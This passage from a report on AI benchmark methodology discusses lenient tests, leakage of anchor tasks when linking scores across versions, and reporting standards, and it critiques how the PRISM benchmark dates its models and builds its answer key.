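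Lenient tests also distort scores. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that Verified had accepted from 30 leading systems, and all 30 changed rank. Lenient tests can hide a drop in scores on tasks published after a model's training cutoff, because the model can pass with a poor fix whether or not it remembers the good one. Evaluators should therefore audit the tests before interpreting a fall in scores, and the audit should cover tasks that models pass as well as those they fail.

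### Keeping scores comparable

A refreshed benchmark may be harder or easier than the last version. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how much difficulty varies between versions, but in their assessment four of the five benchmarks that rely on recent material do not control for this.

One solution is to keep some tasks, called anchors, from one version to the next. Suppose an old model scored 50% on a benchmark's January version and 50% on the 200 tasks that the organisers keep as anchors for July. The organisers then test a new model on the July version, which adds 200 new tasks.

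| | Anchors | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not yet tested |
| New model | 62% | 55% |

The new model scores 7 points lower on the new tasks than on the anchors, so the organisers might conclude that the new tasks are 7 points harder. They would then add 7 points to its 55%, giving 62% on the January scale, and report a 12-point improvement over the old model.

But the anchors have been public for six months and may be in the new model's training data. If it memorised 20% of them and solves those at a rate of 90%, its success rate on the rest is 55%, because

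0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.62.

The new tasks are then no harder than the anchors, and the real improvement is 5 points. Anchors are the tasks most likely to leak because they stay in use the longest. A leak makes the new tasks look harder than they are.

Rerunning the old model on the new tasks would reveal the mistake. If it scores 50% again, the two sets are equally hard for it, and something other than difficulty must explain the new model's 7-point fall. This is the difference-in-differences method again, so it works only if the old model trained on neither set. With 200 tasks in each set, the margin of error on the fall is nearly 10 points, so a real benchmark would need more tasks or several old models.

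Open-weight models are the best choice for reruns because they stay available and unchanged. The test conditions also have to stay the same. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety validated its setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

Organisers can protect anchors, the shared tasks used to link scores between versions, by keeping them private and using each set for only two consecutive versions, but linking errors then accumulate. If each link has an independent margin of error of 5 points, a comparison across four links has a margin of 10. Reporting scores separately for each time window is simpler and avoids converting scores between versions, though the windows may still differ in difficulty. Either way, a single running average is a poor choice because it combines expired tasks with clean ones, in a mix that differs between models.

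### What a report must state

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with the results of task audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks and, if some tasks are cleaner than others, a second score on the cleaner ones. The two scores can differ greatly. When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks they had flagged as contaminated from Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages, leading systems lost up to 55.9% of their original scores. The remaining tasks may be harder, so a report should also compare the difficulty of the removed and remaining tasks.

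Epoch AI gives a good example of how to report test conditions on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It states that agents have no network access and that it deletes all version history from after each issue. It also dates changes to its software and notes when it expects them not to affect existing scores.

A report on a benchmark split by date should give readers enough information to redo the split if a cutoff turns out to be wrong. The table applies this standard to *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, May 2026), which compares five automated reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 conference papers. *PRISM* states that every paper and its reviews came out after the training cutoff of every system.

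| What to state | Detail needed | What PRISM reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model dates | Cutoff and release date of each exact version, with the source | A general assurance, but no dates |
| Dating rule | The event that dates a task, and the version of the text used | The conference and year, not the first preprint |
| Task counts | Number in each time window | 200 papers each from ICML 2025, NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026 |
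| Tool access | Search, files, version history and date limits | One system, DeepReview, retrieves related papers, with no stated date limit |
| Exposure checks | Method, control group and results | Only the argument from dates |
| Drift | Changes in topics, difficulty and labels | An unchanged ranking in earlier years, without figures |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for scores and differences | The spread of each score, and significance tests |

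The missing model dates are the main weakness. Phan and colleagues replaced the original language models in two of the systems. They write that they standardised on one model, but they name Qwen3-14B for TreeReview and "Qwen-3.5-14B" for Reviewer2. Qwen3 has no published cutoff and came out in spring 2025, months after authors had submitted their ICML 2025 papers and perhaps posted preprints. If Reviewer2 used a model from the Qwen3.5 family, which Alibaba released in early 2026, that model's training data could include papers and reviews from all three conferences.

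This matters because Reviewer2 produced one of the most striking results, finding 64% of the critical flaws in the answer key, compared with 31% for human reviewers. Remembered reviews could have helped, but the way the key was made is a more obvious explanation. Phan and colleagues built it by combining the flaws from human and AI reviews that another language model judged valid. A system that lists many plausible flaws therefore adds to the key on which it is graded.

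A claim that the ranking is unchanged also needs figures. Three systems scored 0.967, 0.969 and 0.972 on how well reviews put serious problems first, and chance could easily reorder scores this close in another sample. An identical order on every measure would therefore be surprising.

Another of PRISM's findings is less vulnerable to contamination. Human reviews differed significantly between accepted and rejected papers on several measures, but only one automated system's reviews did, and on only one measure. A system that remembered the original reviews or decisions should have separated the two groups better, so memory is unlikely to explain the weak separation.
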